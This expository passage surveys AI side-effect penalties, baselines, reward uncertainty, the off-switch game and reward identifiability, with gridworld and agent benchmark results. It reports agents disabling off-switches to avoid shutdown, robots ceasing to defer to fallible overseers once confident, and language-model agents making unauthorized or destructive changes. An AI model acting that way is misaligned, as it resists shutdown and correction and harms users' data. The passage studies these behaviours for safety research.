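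A stepwise baseline prevents this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the robot is penalized for rescuing the vase only once. But the comparison must also include delayed effects. If the robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the robot did nothing, so the robot is never penalized. The usual solution is to simulate doing nothing after the action and after the alternative of inaction, then compare the two futures.

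Even this fails when a robot opens its front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The simulation predicts the damage as soon as the robot opens the door, so the robot receives the penalty then. Once the robot is outside, doing nothing would leave the door open, so the new baseline includes the broken vase. Closing the door would not cancel the earlier penalty, so the robot leaves it open. A baseline that runs from the beginning, with the robot still at home and the vase intact, does give the robot a reason to close the door.

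The robot should therefore undo the effects of opening the door but not the rescue from the conveyor belt. The 2020 paper recommends the baseline that allows the robot to undo both, and relies on the task reward to prevent it from undoing the rescue. If the robot is rewarded for every moment the vase is intact, and not just for lifting it off the belt, it has no reason to put the vase back. This seems reasonable, since the designer knows she wants the vase saved.

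### Any change, or only losses

Relative reachability penalizes only losses in what the robot can do, whereas AUP also penalizes gains. *Conservative Agency* shows why penalizing gains can be useful with a test in which the robot will be shut down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. A robot that is shut down can earn no reward, so disabling the switch is a large gain compared with doing nothing. The robot disabled the switch and went on to its goal when the penalty covered only losses, but left the switch alone when the penalty covered any change.

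This worked only when the robot looked far enough ahead. A version that compared single steps also disabled the switch, because waiting one more step made little difference to what it could still do. That comparison gave a penalty of 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would have given 250.

The full version of AUP, with nine steps of look-ahead and a stepwise baseline, passed all five of the paper's gridworld tests, while relative reachability with its original baseline passed three. The difference came mostly from the baseline and the treatment of gains, and Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five with the same choices.

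### Tests in gridworlds

The future-task experiments from 2020 show how much the filter matters. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and the robot can take the dish on its way to a goal. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest route. In Box, the gridworld from Leike and colleagues, the robot must push a box aside. In the coin worlds, the robot irreversibly collects two or three coins and can save time by pushing boxes against walls. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per run.

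| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, filtered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Neural network version, no filter | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Neural network version, filtered | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

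Reversibility failed in Box because, although the robot can push the box back, it then ends up on the wrong side of the box and can't restore the starting state. The exact method ran out of memory with three coins. The neural network version could handle that world but still left about one side effect per run. The filtered reward worked as intended in worlds its designers had built to test it, but became less reliable when they had to approximate it.

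### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test environment and noted that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to worlds of that size. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. The world also contains fragile green patterns that don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how far these end up from where they would have been without the agent.

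In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents in SafeLife using PPO, with and without attainable utility preservation (AUP). After 100,000 steps of random exploration, a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward, so nobody had to design one.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
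|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

They suspect that destroying a pattern lowers what an agent can achieve under most rewards, so almost any auxiliary reward can be used to detect the damage. With a simpler penalty, for any difference from the starting state, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP in two of the static tasks but earned less reward. In the last task, where the world changes by itself, it wandered about and usually earned nothing.

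These are good results for a method that uses no information about green cells, but the agents were playing levels they had trained on. When every run used a new level, side effects tended to increase, although they stayed below PPO's. The penalty also takes effect only as the agent learns, so it doesn't prevent damage during training.

### Setting the coefficient

The SafeLife agent became more conservative when its final λ increased from 0.1 to 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving. In the *Conservative Agency* gridworlds, the robot never finished its task when λ was above 1. Finishing ended the run and made all auxiliary reward unattainable, so reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 but also a penalty of λ.

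*Conservative Agency* suggests starting with a high coefficient β and lowering it until the robot does something useful. Whether this is safe depends on how much the task is worth. In the six-cell world with relative reachability, suppose the errand is worth 20 by the detour and 22 by the direct route. As β falls, the robot stays at home until β reaches about 44, then takes the detour, and breaks the vase only when β is below 8. But if the errand is worth only 3 by the detour and 5 by the direct route, the robot stays at home until β reaches about 7.1 and then takes the direct route and breaks the vase, so no value of β gets this errand done with the vase intact.

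Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the coefficient during use instead. Their method replaces AUP's Q-values with scores from any set of evaluators, including small language models. After each action it updates

λ ← λ + η × (loss − α),

where the loss measures the harm just done, α is the rate of harm the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. They prove that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below α, provided that a safe fallback action always exists and the harm is observable.

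Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical actions. In one game, a language-model agent without the penalty committed violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 10%, the agent's violation rate was 10.9% and its reward 49.0. The method largely solves the tuning problem for frequent, visible and tolerable harms. It helps much less with a unique vase, since λ rises only after the damage. Overman and Bayati also say it suits extremely rare catastrophes less well.

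### When doing nothing is a poor baseline

If a robot is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the cup holder, so a stepwise penalty doesn't discourage the robot from spilling it. Krakovna and colleagues raised this case in 2018 and suggested "keep following the road" as a better baseline, but acknowledged that such a default is hard to define in general.

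Later work has mostly let the designer pick a baseline for each application. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the harm rate relative to a reference action, which the designer can specify in advance or take from an existing policy. The MACHIAVELLI games have no "do nothing" option, so Overman and Bayati used the available action with the fewest predicted violations as the reference. This is sensible, but it requires a model that can already recognize violations, whereas the original penalties were meant to work without anyone saying what counts as harm.

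The older design choices are also still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines a stepwise baseline with a penalty on losses only. The robot in *Conservative Agency* disabled its off-switch under the same combination.

### Changes that people want

A penalty on lost options applies even if no one wants to keep them. In Shah and colleagues' battery test, for example, penalties kept the robot from making a change that Alice wanted. Penalizing gains as well as losses makes this worse because it also discourages improvements.

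The standard reply is that the task reward can outweigh the penalty, as it does for the omelette. This works only for changes the designer thought to reward, and Alice's incomplete proxy in the battery test left out the train. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, or learning from human feedback which future tasks are likely. Either would help, but the penalty would then depend on knowledge of human preferences, which it was meant to work without.

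### Language-model agents

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines a side effect as any change the user has not authorized, because an assistant that handles email and calendars can't list every state of an office and work out which ones remain reachable. Its benchmark specifies the authorized changes for each of 201 office tasks. A request to reply to a customer, for example, does not authorize the agent to comment on a linked internal ticket.

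Eleven language models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, with rates from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The rate was 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The models had been told to ask in such cases, but made a change anyway 38.8% of the time. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. For three models, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52–71%, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13–17 percentage points. These office tasks thus involve the same trade-off that λ controls in a gridworld. A list of permissions avoids the baseline problem, but someone has to write one for every task.

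Developers also train against particular side effects. OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits, so it trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not reverting them. General penalties were meant to replace this approach, in which designers deal with each side effect after noticing it.

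Recent papers again use reversibility to sort an agent's actions before it takes them. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that a language model's context can always be rolled back but its effects on the world often can't, and calls an action irreversible if undoing it is impossible or prohibitively expensive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also proposes reversibility classes for agents' actions, and cites relative reachability. A single "irreversible" class would repeat the problem of the egg and the burnt kitchen by grouping minor effects with serious ones, since an agent can't unsend a thank-you note or restore a database without a backup. *POLAR* (2026) instead gives each action a graded score and blocks those that are hard to reverse. Such guards need accurate information about what each tool does. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol,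 a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a provider label a tool "read-only" or "destructive" but treats these labels only as hints.

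## Reward uncertainty and side-effect penalties compared

A robot that is unsure of its reward and expects a correction behaves as if it had a side-effect penalty. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* shows this for the delayed specification game, in which the human reveals the true reward with probability q at each step. The resulting penalty resembles the ones researchers have built, but the differences affect the robot's behavior.

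### A penalty derived from uncertainty

Until the correction arrives, the robot in this game maximizes

Σ [(1 − q)γ]ⁱ × [(1 − q)R̄(sᵢ) + qA(sᵢ)].

Here R̄ is the mean reward, and A(s) is the most the robot could earn from state s if it knew the true reward, averaged over the possible rewards. Dividing the second bracket by 1 − q turns it into R̄(sᵢ) + q/(1 − q) × A(sᵢ) without changing how the policies rank.

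Now pick a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and let Bᵢ be the average value of A at step i for a robot that has followed the baseline from the start. Nothing the real robot does can change Bᵢ. Subtracting q/(1 − q) × Bᵢ at every step therefore lowers the total for every policy by the same amount, and the reward at each step becomes

R̄(sᵢ) − q/(1 − q) × [Bᵢ − A(sᵢ)].

This is a task reward minus a coefficient times the loss of attainable value relative to a baseline. The coefficient is the odds that the human reveals the true reward at any given step.

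For the vase at p = 0.1, cutting through earns 1 on average, but A falls from 1.8 to 0 and stays there. If the baseline is to wait at the shelf, the robot incurs a penalty of 1.8 times the coefficient at every later step. The table gives the total of these penalties for γ = 0.99.

| Chance of correction per step, q | Coefficient | Total penalty for cutting through | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
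| 0.5 | 1 | 1.76 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 1.63 | Wait |
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.90 | Cut through |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.16 | Cut through |

When q falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the coefficient shrinks by a factor of eleven, but the total penalty falls by less than half. This is because a correction is less likely at each step, so the robot expects to incur the penalty for longer.

Both columns still go to 0 as q does, because a robot that will never learn the true reward gains nothing by staying ready to pursue it. One version of the paper contradicts the formula by stating that the coefficient grows without bound as q goes to 0 and suggesting that a penalty should become more conservative when the correction is further off.

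This also changes what the coefficient means. Turner and colleagues' *Conservative Agency* loosely interprets λ, the coefficient in attainable utility preservation (AUP), as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be misspecified. In the game, doubts about the reward determine how much A can fall, and the coefficient depends only on the chance of a correction. A designer who thought the reward was probably wrong but expected never to fix it would therefore set the coefficient to 0.

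### Differences from attainable utility preservation

AUP adds up the absolute changes in its auxiliary totals, whereas gains cancel losses in the game's formula. When the robot steps onto the vase in the six-cell world, AUP counts a change of 102, while a signed version would count a net loss of 100. The difference is small for the vase but large for an off-switch, because AUP penalizes disabling the switch and a signed formula rewards it.

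The choice of baseline affects the robot's behavior in AUP, because AUP takes the absolute value of the difference from the baseline. In the game, the baseline is only a constant, so the robot behaves the same whether it is compared with a robot that does nothing or one that destroys the house. AUP also penalizes a change once, when the robot makes it, while the game's penalty continues for as long as the loss lasts.

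The two approaches differ most in where their rewards come from. In the game, R̄ and A come from the same probability distribution, so the task reward and the penalty both reflect the robot's beliefs about the human. In AUP, the designer writes the task reward and may draw the auxiliary rewards at random. Those random rewards couldn't serve as the robot's beliefs about the task, because they give every state the same mean reward.

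*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* does not derive any existing penalty as a solution to the game. The closest match is the baseline-free version of the future-task reward that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020. It roughly corresponds to a robot that thinks the true reward is for reaching a single state and considers every state equally likely to be that one.

### Scoring a penalty by the game's standard

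The paper also tests AUP in two gridworlds. In Options, the box-pushing world of Leike and colleagues, a crate can get stuck in a corner. In Damage, the agent can bump into a person who paces across its route. The visible reward is given only for being at the goal. A standard agent maximized this reward, while an AUP agent also received a penalty based on 20 random auxiliary rewards.

The researchers then scored both agents on rewards that neither had seen. An agent's score was what it earned under the hidden reward in its first 10 steps, plus the most it could earn afterward if it learned that reward at step 10. The hidden rewards came from three distributions: a set of 1,000 random rewards, a single designed reward that gives 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect, and the negation of that designed reward. The table shows how the AUP agent scored relative to the standard one.

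| Hidden reward | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random: cases where AUP scored higher | 780 of 1,000 | 493 of 1,000 |
| Random: mean advantage | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random: median advantage | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Designed reward: advantage | 472 | 495 |
| Negated reward: advantage | −2 | −20 |

With the discount factor of 0.996, a reward of 1 at every step forever totals 250, so a mean advantage of 15.59 is modest. A loss of 2 at every step totals 500, close to the advantage under the designed reward. The standard agent had caused a side effect that it could not undo after the correction.

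The results for the negated reward, under which the agent gains by causing the side effect, show why it makes sense to hold back. The AUP agent had not caused the side effect by step 10, but it lost only a little because it still could. An agent that leaves the crate free can push it into the corner later, but it can't get the crate out once it is wedged there.

The evidence from random rewards is weaker. The researchers drew the 1,000 test rewards from the same uniform distribution as AUP's auxiliary rewards. This should have favored AUP, but in Damage the agent did better only about half the time. Its mean advantage there came from a minority of large gains, and the researchers did not know why the two worlds differed. The designed reward was an easy test, since Turner and colleagues had developed AUP to pass similar cases.

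The researchers also tested a version of AUP without the absolute value, which penalized gains in average attainable value and rewarded losses. This is the opposite of the game's incentive, but the agent behaved exactly as before until the correction, which makes the good scores harder to explain. These two worlds therefore can't show which treatment of gains and losses works better. No agent in the test maximized the game's own objective, so the scores also don't show how close AUP came to the best possible result.

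### Five hard cases

Penalties and reward posteriors often lead an agent to the same action, because many irreversible changes are also unwelcome. The table covers cases where they are likely to differ. The penalty column assumes a baseline of doing nothing, and the column for preferences inferred from the room refers to RLSP, Shah and colleagues' algorithm. Researchers have tested only some of these combinations, and the entries for the rest follow from the definitions.

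| Case | Side-effect penalty | Risk-averse planning over a posterior | Preferences inferred from the room | Waiting for a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible change that people want | Blocks it unless the task reward is large enough | Blocks it if a plausible reward counts heavily against it | Makes it if the room shows that people want it | Delays it if the possible rewards disagree |
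| Reversible change that people hate | Barely discourages it | Avoids it if a plausible reward counts against it | Avoids it if the room shows that people mind | Avoids it only if the mean reward is against it |
| Harm with no evidence about it | Avoids it | Avoids it, given a suitable reference point | Causes it | Avoids it while a correction is likely |
| New and good thing | Gives no reason to seek it | Avoids it | Ignores it | Takes it if the mean reward is high enough |
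| Harm caused by others | Allows it | Depends on the reference point | Prevents it if the room shows that people mind | May prevent it, and harmless changes too |

Relative reachability penalizes breaking eggs equally whether or not anyone wants an omelette. For a robot that expects a correction, breaking eggs is a loss only if they would be more useful unbroken under one of its possible rewards. If the owner may want either an omelette or boiled eggs, the robot has a reason to wait. If every possible reward favors an omelette, it can start cooking. RLSP can also infer that people want a change nobody requested, as when a robot using it spent the last battery to keep the toy train running.

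Suppose the robot's owner is blind and the robot moves a chair into the middle of the room to clean behind it. The robot can reverse this change in ten steps, so with γ = 0.99, the reachability of any state falls by at most 0.1, whereas a permanent loss can lower it by 1. With γ = 1, relative reachability gives no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues observed the same property in 2018, when an undiscounted penalty that covered only losses gave no penalty for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt, because the robot could put it back. The owner may trip over the chair long before the robot returns it. Waiting for a correction gives little protection, since moving the chair hardly affects A. The robot leaves the chair alone only if it has some reason to think the owner minds.

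Penalties have their clearest advantage when there is no evidence about a possible harm, as with the distant vase in the tests by Shah and colleagues. A penalty could in principle also discourage a robot from using up the oxygen in the atmosphere, because doing so would make a great many states unreachable.

The prospect of a correction gives similar protection, even with a prior that contains no information about people's wishes. In the earlier example, the owner gives the lost vase a weight of −10 or +10 with equal probability, so cutting through at once is worth 2 on average. A robot that learns the weight before acting goes round for 0 if it is −10 and cuts through for 12 if it is +10, which averages 6. With γ = 0.99, the robot will wait if it expects the correction within about 198 steps, because breaking the vase now would rule out the better choice in half the cases.

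Most of these methods, including risk-averse planning, handle good new things poorly. A penalty on losses neither discourages nor encourages the robot to open a door to new options, and AUP discourages it. *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, a research proposal on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a very skilled AI surgeon that might hurt its patients to keep their pain after operations at the usual level. A robot that waits for a correction is bolder because it is still risk-neutral. The unfamiliar chest is worth 100 with probability 0.95 and −1 otherwise, so opening it at once is worth 94.95 on average, while waiting to learn what is inside is worth only about 86 at q = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

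The choice of baseline matters most when something other than the agent causes the harm. If a vase is about to fall through no action of the robot's, a baseline of doing nothing includes the broken vase, so the robot has no incentive to catch it. Krakovna and colleagues accept this because they don't count a bad outcome the robot didn't cause as a side effect of its actions. The starting state can be a worse baseline. When Turner and colleagues compared the agent's options with those in the starting state, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person.

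The game does not solve this problem, because its baseline is only a constant. A robot that thinks any state might be the goal would take the owner's lunch, like the future-task robot without a baseline. It leaves the lunch alone only if its possible rewards reflect the owner's wish to eat. *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* makes this a general criticism of penalties. A person eating sushi they ordered and a vase smashing are both irreversible, and a formula that measures distance from a baseline doesn't distinguish the good event from the bad one.

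RLSP could distinguish them if it inferred the right preferences. Krakovna and colleagues expected it to interfere in changing environments because it uses the starting state as its baseline. RLSP did not try to hold the toy train in place, but the train moves in a circle, so the test did not involve a lasting change made by someone else.

### What each approach needs

None of these methods works without some input from the designer, although the inputs differ.

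| Approach | What the designer must provide | When it goes wrong | Does it respond to evidence about people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | A baseline, a coefficient and a way to compute which states are reachable | People want a lasting change or hate a temporary one | No |
| AUP | A "do nothing" action, a coefficient and auxiliary rewards | In the same cases, and when the change is an improvement | No |
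| Inverse reward design with risk-averse planning | A proxy reward, its training environment, a prior, features and a reference point | The designer overlooked a fault in training, or something new is good | Yes, from the proxy reward |
| RLSP | Features, a transition rule, the time people have been acting and a weight on the task | The state of the room does not reflect anyone's choices | Yes, from the state of the room |
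| Delayed specification game | A distribution over rewards and a chance of correction | The correction never comes, or the robot can influence it | Only when the human reveals the reward |

The coefficient and the weight on the task both set how much task performance the robot will give up to leave things alone, and neither follows from the method. In the game, q/(1 − q) follows from the setup, but only after the designer has estimated q and put all the possible rewards on a common scale.

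### Ignoring preferences or misreading them

The main argument for penalties is that they don't require a correct guess about what people want. AUP does not assume that the true reward is among the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues needed only five random auxiliary rewards to discourage side effects. If a robot's ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to its ability to pursue another, a designer might need an enormous number. They conclude that many goals depend on the same things, so a robot that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the right one. They also point out that RLSP assumes the true reward is linear in a given set of features, while AUP does not.

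A posterior can also be wrong about a harm that a penalty would have discouraged. Krakovna and colleagues object that inverse reward design relies on the proxy reward being right for the training environment. In the shelf example, suppose the designer trains the robot in a room with a vase, forgets to penalize breaking it, and doesn't notice when it breaks. The robot treats her proxy as a considered choice and lowers p from 0.1 to 0.00004. Even a fairly risk-averse planner will then take the shortcut. A robot with a side-effect penalty and no model of the designer would infer nothing from her oversight, so the penalty for breaking the vase would still apply.

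However, the connection between goals covers only some of what people care about. Moving the blind owner's chair leaves almost every random goal as easy to reach as before, so drawing more random goals would not help. A penalty also stays fixed even when it makes the robot too careful. If nine vases in ten are junk, a robot that always goes around them earns an average of 1.8 less per errand than one that knows which vases matter, while a robot that breaks every vase earns only 0.8 less. If the loss of a valued vase has a weight of −40, breaking every vase becomes the worse policy, earning 3.8 less per errand. Whether a penalty's fixed caution is worthwhile therefore depends on how much people stand to lose, which the penalty does not measure.

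Several proposals combine the two approaches. Turner and colleagues suggest training a robot to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then using those tasks as auxiliary rewards when it gets a more ambitious job. The penalty would then be based on things people have already asked for. Krakovna and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and others in which the robot may change some features of the world freely but asks a supervisor before changing others. *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so* proposes placing agents in many simulations of people going about their lives, so that the agents learn what usually happens to sushi and vases. This would supply some of the missing information about people, though what usually happens is not always what people want.

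In a comment on that proposal, one of the RLSP researchers notes that their work already combined a learned reward with a stated goal, but says the method was not very principled. The commenter considers an assistance game more principled. In such a game, the request and the state of the room would both be evidence about a single reward, so nobody would have to choose a weight for adding two separate rewards.

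Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a side-effect penalty as the prior for a learned reward. At the shelf, this could mean starting from p = 0.3 for any fragile object that nobody has mentioned. The robot would take the detour at first, as it would with a penalty. If it then saw the owner cut through the shelf and break a similar vase, p would fall to about 0.0002 under the choice model with β = 1, and the robot would stop taking the detour. A fixed penalty can't adjust like this. But the robot now relies on its model of the owner. If she broke that vase by accident, the robot may later break one she wanted to keep.

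## How caution fades as the agent becomes confident

A robot that starts from p = 0.3 for every fragile object becomes less careful as it learns which ones its owner doesn't mind losing. How long it stays cautious depends on its planning rule and on whether the evidence can show which objects the owner minds losing. We assume for now that the robot's model is correct, so the true reward is among its candidates and the evidence arises the way it expects.

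### Counting observations

Suppose the vase is junk and the robot starts at p = 0.5. Each day, the robot watches how the owner handles the vase. She is careless with probability 2/3 if it is junk and 1/3 if she values it, so each careless day halves the odds that she values it. After n careless days in a row, p = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ).

The table shows what different robots would do at the shelf after each number of days. Waiting to learn the truth loses 0.2, as in the original example. The last column is for a robot that plans for the worst case among 100 rewards sampled from its posterior. The column gives the chance that the vase has no value under any of the sampled rewards, in which case that robot cuts through.

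| Careless days | p | Maximizes average reward | Can wait and learn | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Chance that 100 samples miss the vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Goes round | Waits | Goes round | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | Either | Waits | Goes round | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.11 | Cuts through | Waits | Goes round | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.059 | Cuts through | Waits | Goes round | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.030 | Cuts through | Waits | Goes round | 0.05 |
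| 6 | 0.015 | Cuts through | Cuts through | Cuts through | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.004 | Cuts through | Cuts through | Cuts through | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.001 | Cuts through | Cuts through | Cuts through | 0.91 |

The averaging robot breaks the vase from the third observation on. The robot that can wait stops waiting when p falls below 0.025, and the CVaR robot breaks the vase when p falls below 0.02. Both changes happen at the sixth observation.

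A robot that took the worst case over every reward with positive probability would never stop being cautious, because p never reaches zero. Taking the worst case over a sample of rewards can make the robot less cautious, but only by chance. After seven observations, two robots with identical beliefs could easily treat the same vase differently because they drew different samples.

A robot with a fixed side-effect penalty of 3 for breaking the vase goes around it whether it has made ten observations or none. With a penalty of 1, it breaks the vase in every row.

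Because p shrinks exponentially, a much stricter rule delays the shortcut relatively little. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the CVaR robot wait until the ninth observation instead of the sixth, and lowering it to 0.001 makes it wait until the thirteenth. Raising the stakes has a similar effect. If a valued vase had a weight of −10,000 instead of −10, the averaging robot would take the shortcut from the thirteenth observation instead of the third.

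Caution can also weaken before it disappears. With γ = 0.99 and a fixed chance of correction per step, the robot accepts an average wait of up to 99 steps after the third observation. That limit falls to 33, 14 and then 7 steps after the next three observations.

Real evidence would be more mixed than six careless days in a row. A careful day doubles the odds that the vase matters, and one day in three is careful even when the vase is junk. The odds would then take 18 days, on average, to fall as far as they do after those six careless days.

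### The off-switch game

A robot's incentive to let a human overrule it fades in a similar way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this incentive in response to the worry that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards.

In their game, the robot considers an action worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch the robot off.

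Without asking, the best the robot can do on average is max(E[U], 0). A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so letting her decide is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring to her is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. This gain is the value of information in a different setting, and for the vase at p = 0.1 it is again 0.8.

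If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with a mean of 1, the gain depends on the standard deviation as follows.

| Standard deviation of U | Gain from letting a rational human decide |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.0000018 |

When U has a mean of 1, reducing its standard deviation from 1 to 0.25 makes the gain more than 40,000 times smaller. The human improves on the robot's own choice only when U is negative, which at a standard deviation of 0.25 means at least four standard deviations below the mean. Raising the mean from 1 to 2 also reduces the gain, from 0.083 to 0.0085 when the standard deviation is 1.

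If asking takes no time and the human is perfectly rational, even the smallest gain from asking is enough to stop the robot from disabling the switch. But if asking takes time worth 0.01, the robot with a standard deviation of 0.5 will act on its own.

The human's decision also has to depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, her decision would give the robot no information about U, and the robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

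### When the human makes mistakes

As a robot becomes more confident, it has more reason to bypass a human who makes mistakes. Suppose the owner follows the choice model of Jeon and colleagues with β = 1. If the vase is junk, she still stops the robot from taking the shortcut about 12% of the time, which loses 0.24 on average. If she values the vase, she almost always prevents a loss of 8. The robot therefore defers to her only while p is above about 0.029, so it stops deferring at the sixth observation even though asking has no penalty. It stops deferring at the fourth observation if the owner is less reliable (β = 0.5) and at the eighth if she is more reliable (β = 2).

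For bell-shaped beliefs with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term reflects how well her decisions track U, and it disappears as σ² goes to zero. The second term remains if she makes mistakes, because she sometimes overrules a robot that is right. A robot that is certain of U therefore defers only to a perfectly rational human.

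Sometimes an agent shouldn't defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is certain of its task, and letting the toddler switch it off would be unlikely to lead to a better result.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the human first communicates her preferences and the robot estimates her utilities from that. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty is not sufficient. In the vase example, at p = 0.015, the robot is still slightly unsure about the vase but no longer defers to an owner with β = 1.

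A robot can also defer because the human knows more about the situation. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. An AI that observes everything the human observes has no incentive to defer to her. But giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI less willing to defer. If a robot's owner is the only one who knows there is a vase behind the curtain, the robot could still benefit from asking her, even if it is sure she wants to keep her vases.

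In the original game, the robot can learn more about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

### When evidence settles the question

In the vase example, p eventually approaches 0 if the vase is junk and 1 if the human values it. A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949 gives general conditions for this kind of learning. It assumes that the truth is drawn from the learner's prior and that the learner's repeated observations are independent given the truth. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) states the key condition, which is that any two candidates must predict different distributions of observations. Under these conditions, the learner's beliefs concentrate on the truth.

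Doob's theorem guarantees success only for a set of truths with prior probability 1. It doesn't settle whether the learner succeeds for a truth outside that set, a gap Miller discusses in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018). The gap doesn't matter for a robot with a finite list of candidate rewards, each with a positive prior probability, but the true reward has to be on the list. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the extreme case of a learner who starts out certain of one value and so can never learn any other.

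If two rewards predict the same evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. Economists have studied what the posterior converges to in this case. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that a Bayesian can always analyze a nonidentified model, but for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior.

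Jiang (2016), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, considers a survey that records only the whole-number part of each answer. With enough answers, the average of the recorded numbers becomes very precise, but the average of the original answers could still be anywhere from that number to one more. The posterior converges to the prior restricted to this range. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* similarly finds that, in another class of models, probability vanishes exponentially fast outside the range that fits the data, while the posterior density inside it stays above some positive level.

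Evidence about one thing can still change beliefs about another if the prior links them. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) studies models in which the data determine some quantities and leave others open. In large samples, the posterior for the open quantities is approximately their prior conditional on the determined ones.

Suppose a lamp stands on another shelf, with the same payoffs as the vase, and the robot never gets direct evidence about it. The robot believes that owners who value their vases value their lamps with probability 0.3, and that other owners do so with probability 0.05. As the robot becomes sure that the vase is junk, its probability that the owner values the lamp falls from 0.175 to 0.05 and stays there. This is above the thresholds of 0.025 for waiting and 0.02 for CVaR, so a robot using either rule stays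 careful with the lamp after it has stopped being careful with the vase.

### What behavior leaves undetermined

Watching people behave is never enough to determine their reward completely, even with unlimited data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what remains open for a noisily rational person in a known environment. Let π(a|s) be the probability that she takes action a in state s. Her reward could be

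r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Every choice of v gives a different reward function that explains her behavior perfectly. In this formula, v(s) represents how well she expects to do from state s onward, and observing her policy gives no direct information about it.

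Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. A world with 20 states and 4 actions has 80 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 60 independent numbers. This leaves 20 unknowns, one for each state.

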